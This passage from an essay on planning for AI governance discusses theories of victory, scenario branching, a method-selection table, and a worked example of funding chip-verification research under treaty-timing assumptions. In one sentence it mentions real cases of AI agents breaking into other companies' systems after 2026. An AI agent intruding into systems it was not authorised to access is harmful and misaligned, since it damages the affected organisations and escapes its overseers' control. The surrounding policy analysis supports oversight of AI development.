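| Knows the difficulty before choosing | 45% |

In the third row, a halt has only a 10% chance after a race, because rivals no longer trust the government. In the fourth, cooperating first slightly weakens both later strategies, to 50% for a race and 28% for a halt. These figures are invented, but they fit the researchers' view that governments can move from cooperation to either of the other strategies fairly easily, whereas an arms race is very hard to back out of.

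The number of branches also grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes work by Kilian and colleagues, who listed 14 uncertain features of the future with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They used expert forecasts to narrow these down to four, so the four scenarios are only as reliable as the forecasts. Planners would do better to branch only on facts that would change their actions and that they could learn in time.

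### Planning without past wars

One reader of Katzke and Bullock's essay argued that the approach can't work for AI. The reader said that military planners build theories of victory by studying what has failed in war, and that AI planners have nothing comparable to study.

There is no historical base rate for humanity surviving the arrival of transformative AI. Convergence Analysis reports that forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, superforecasters and subject experts debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without reaching agreement. Planners should therefore distrust any precise probability for a complete chain, including their own estimates.

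But the history of the term counts against the objection. Colin Gray wanted a theory of victory for a kind of war that the superpowers had never fought, and governments had to make decisions about it anyway. Many individual links in AI plans also have track records. Planners can study how inspectors found hidden weapons programmes, how long treaties took to negotiate, and how well export controls worked. After 2026, they can add real cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

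The other planning methods also need a record of past cases. Someone building general advantage has to know which resources turn out to matter, and someone blocking a path to disaster has to know that the path is real. The lack of past cases is a good reason to rely on short chains and frequent checks, whichever method a planner uses.

### Choosing a method

Five features of a problem do most to determine which method suits it.

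| Feature | Plan backward if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the end state | It is a few steps away and people could tell when they had reached it | Work back from a nearer condition or a waystation |
| Number of routes | There are few, or most of them need the same step | Build general advantage, or agree on directions |
| Reversibility | The early steps would do little harm if the later ones never came | Start with steps that leave other strategies open, or block a specific danger |
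| Cost of waiting | Preparation takes longer than the likely warning | Build capacity and wait for better information |
| Reliance on other people | Few people have to agree, and the group can influence them | Write a branch for each likely response |

The rows will sometimes point to different methods. A planner can resolve most conflicts by taking the questions in this order:

1. **Find the starting point.** Choose the nearest condition that several routes need and that an outsider could recognise. If there isn't one, build general advantage.
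2. **Check for harm.** Work back from that condition to a present action, and ask what the action would do if nobody took the later steps. If it would do serious harm, look for a reversible action instead.
3. **Compare the times.** Start now if preparation would take longer than the warning. If it wouldn't, keep the money and staff flexible and write down what would make you start.
4. **Add branches.** If other people's choices matter, decide what to do if they refuse.

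Planners should consider whether a first step is harmful before they consider its timing, because urgency is the usual excuse for a dangerous first step. For example, a government that wants to get ahead before it becomes careful can always say that it would lose a lot by waiting.

Planners can also divide their effort between methods or projects. Suppose a funder thinks that exactly one of two projects will turn out to matter, but isn't sure which. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, all the money should go to the likelier project. In the same way, someone guessing random digits that are 1 four times out of five should always guess 1.

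Research usually has diminishing returns, however. If each doubling of a project's budget adds the same amount of value, and *x* is the share that goes to A, the funder should maximise:

*p* log(*x*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*)

The best split satisfies *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), so *x* = *p*. A funder who is 60% confident in A should give A 60% of the money. Real returns rarely follow this curve exactly, but the curve is a reasonable starting point in a small field where the first few good researchers matter most.

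### Should a funder pay for chip-verification research?

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend and a team asks for all of it to develop ways to verify what other countries do with their AI chips.

A lasting halt is too far away to plan backward from in detail. A nearer condition is that rival governments can check one another's large chip sites without having to trust each other. Outsiders could test this with a trial inspection. A halt, a speed limit on AI research and a deal like Plan A would all require such checks, so the foundation can reasonably work backward from this condition.

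The research would probably do little harm if no treaty followed. The money would be gone, but most of the researchers could move to other security work. A government might use some of the tools to watch its own citizens, so the foundation should prefer methods that reveal as little as possible about individual users.

Timing is the strongest reason to start now, but it also limits what is worth funding. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the requirement will fall below MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ in about 3.9 years if algorithms improve sixfold a year, or 6.3 years if they improve threefold. Suppose, then, that chip verification remains useful for five years, that serious talks have a 15% chance of opening each year, and that verification tools help only if they are ready when talks open.

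| Project | Years in which finished tools could help | Chance that talks open in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year project, starting now | Years 3, 4 and 5 | 39% |
| Three-year project, starting now | Years 4 and 5 | 28% |
| Three-year project, starting in a year | Year 5 | 15% |
| Five-year project, starting now | None | 0% |

A one-year delay nearly halves the chance that the three-year project will be useful. The five-year project has no chance under these assumptions, however good its technology. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that secure controls inside chips will take two to five years to develop, so the foundation should ask the team which end of that range it expects. It should also favour quicker work, such as methods for inspecting large data centres or telling training from ordinary use.

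The foundation can't make governments negotiate, so it needs a plan in case they don't. It could ask the team to design tools that would also help enforce export controls or check a company's own promises. It should also plan for the possibility that chips stop being the right thing to count. If it is 60% confident that chips will remain the best target, and otherwise expects inspectors to need ways of auditing research teams, then under the rule above it would offer the team $6 million and spend $4 million on audits.

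The foundation should pay the $6 million in stages. The first payment could cover a year and end with a trial in which another group hides some training among ordinary work at a data centre and the team tries to find it. If the team can't, even with the operator's full cooperation, the foundation should hold back the rest of the money until somebody has a better method.
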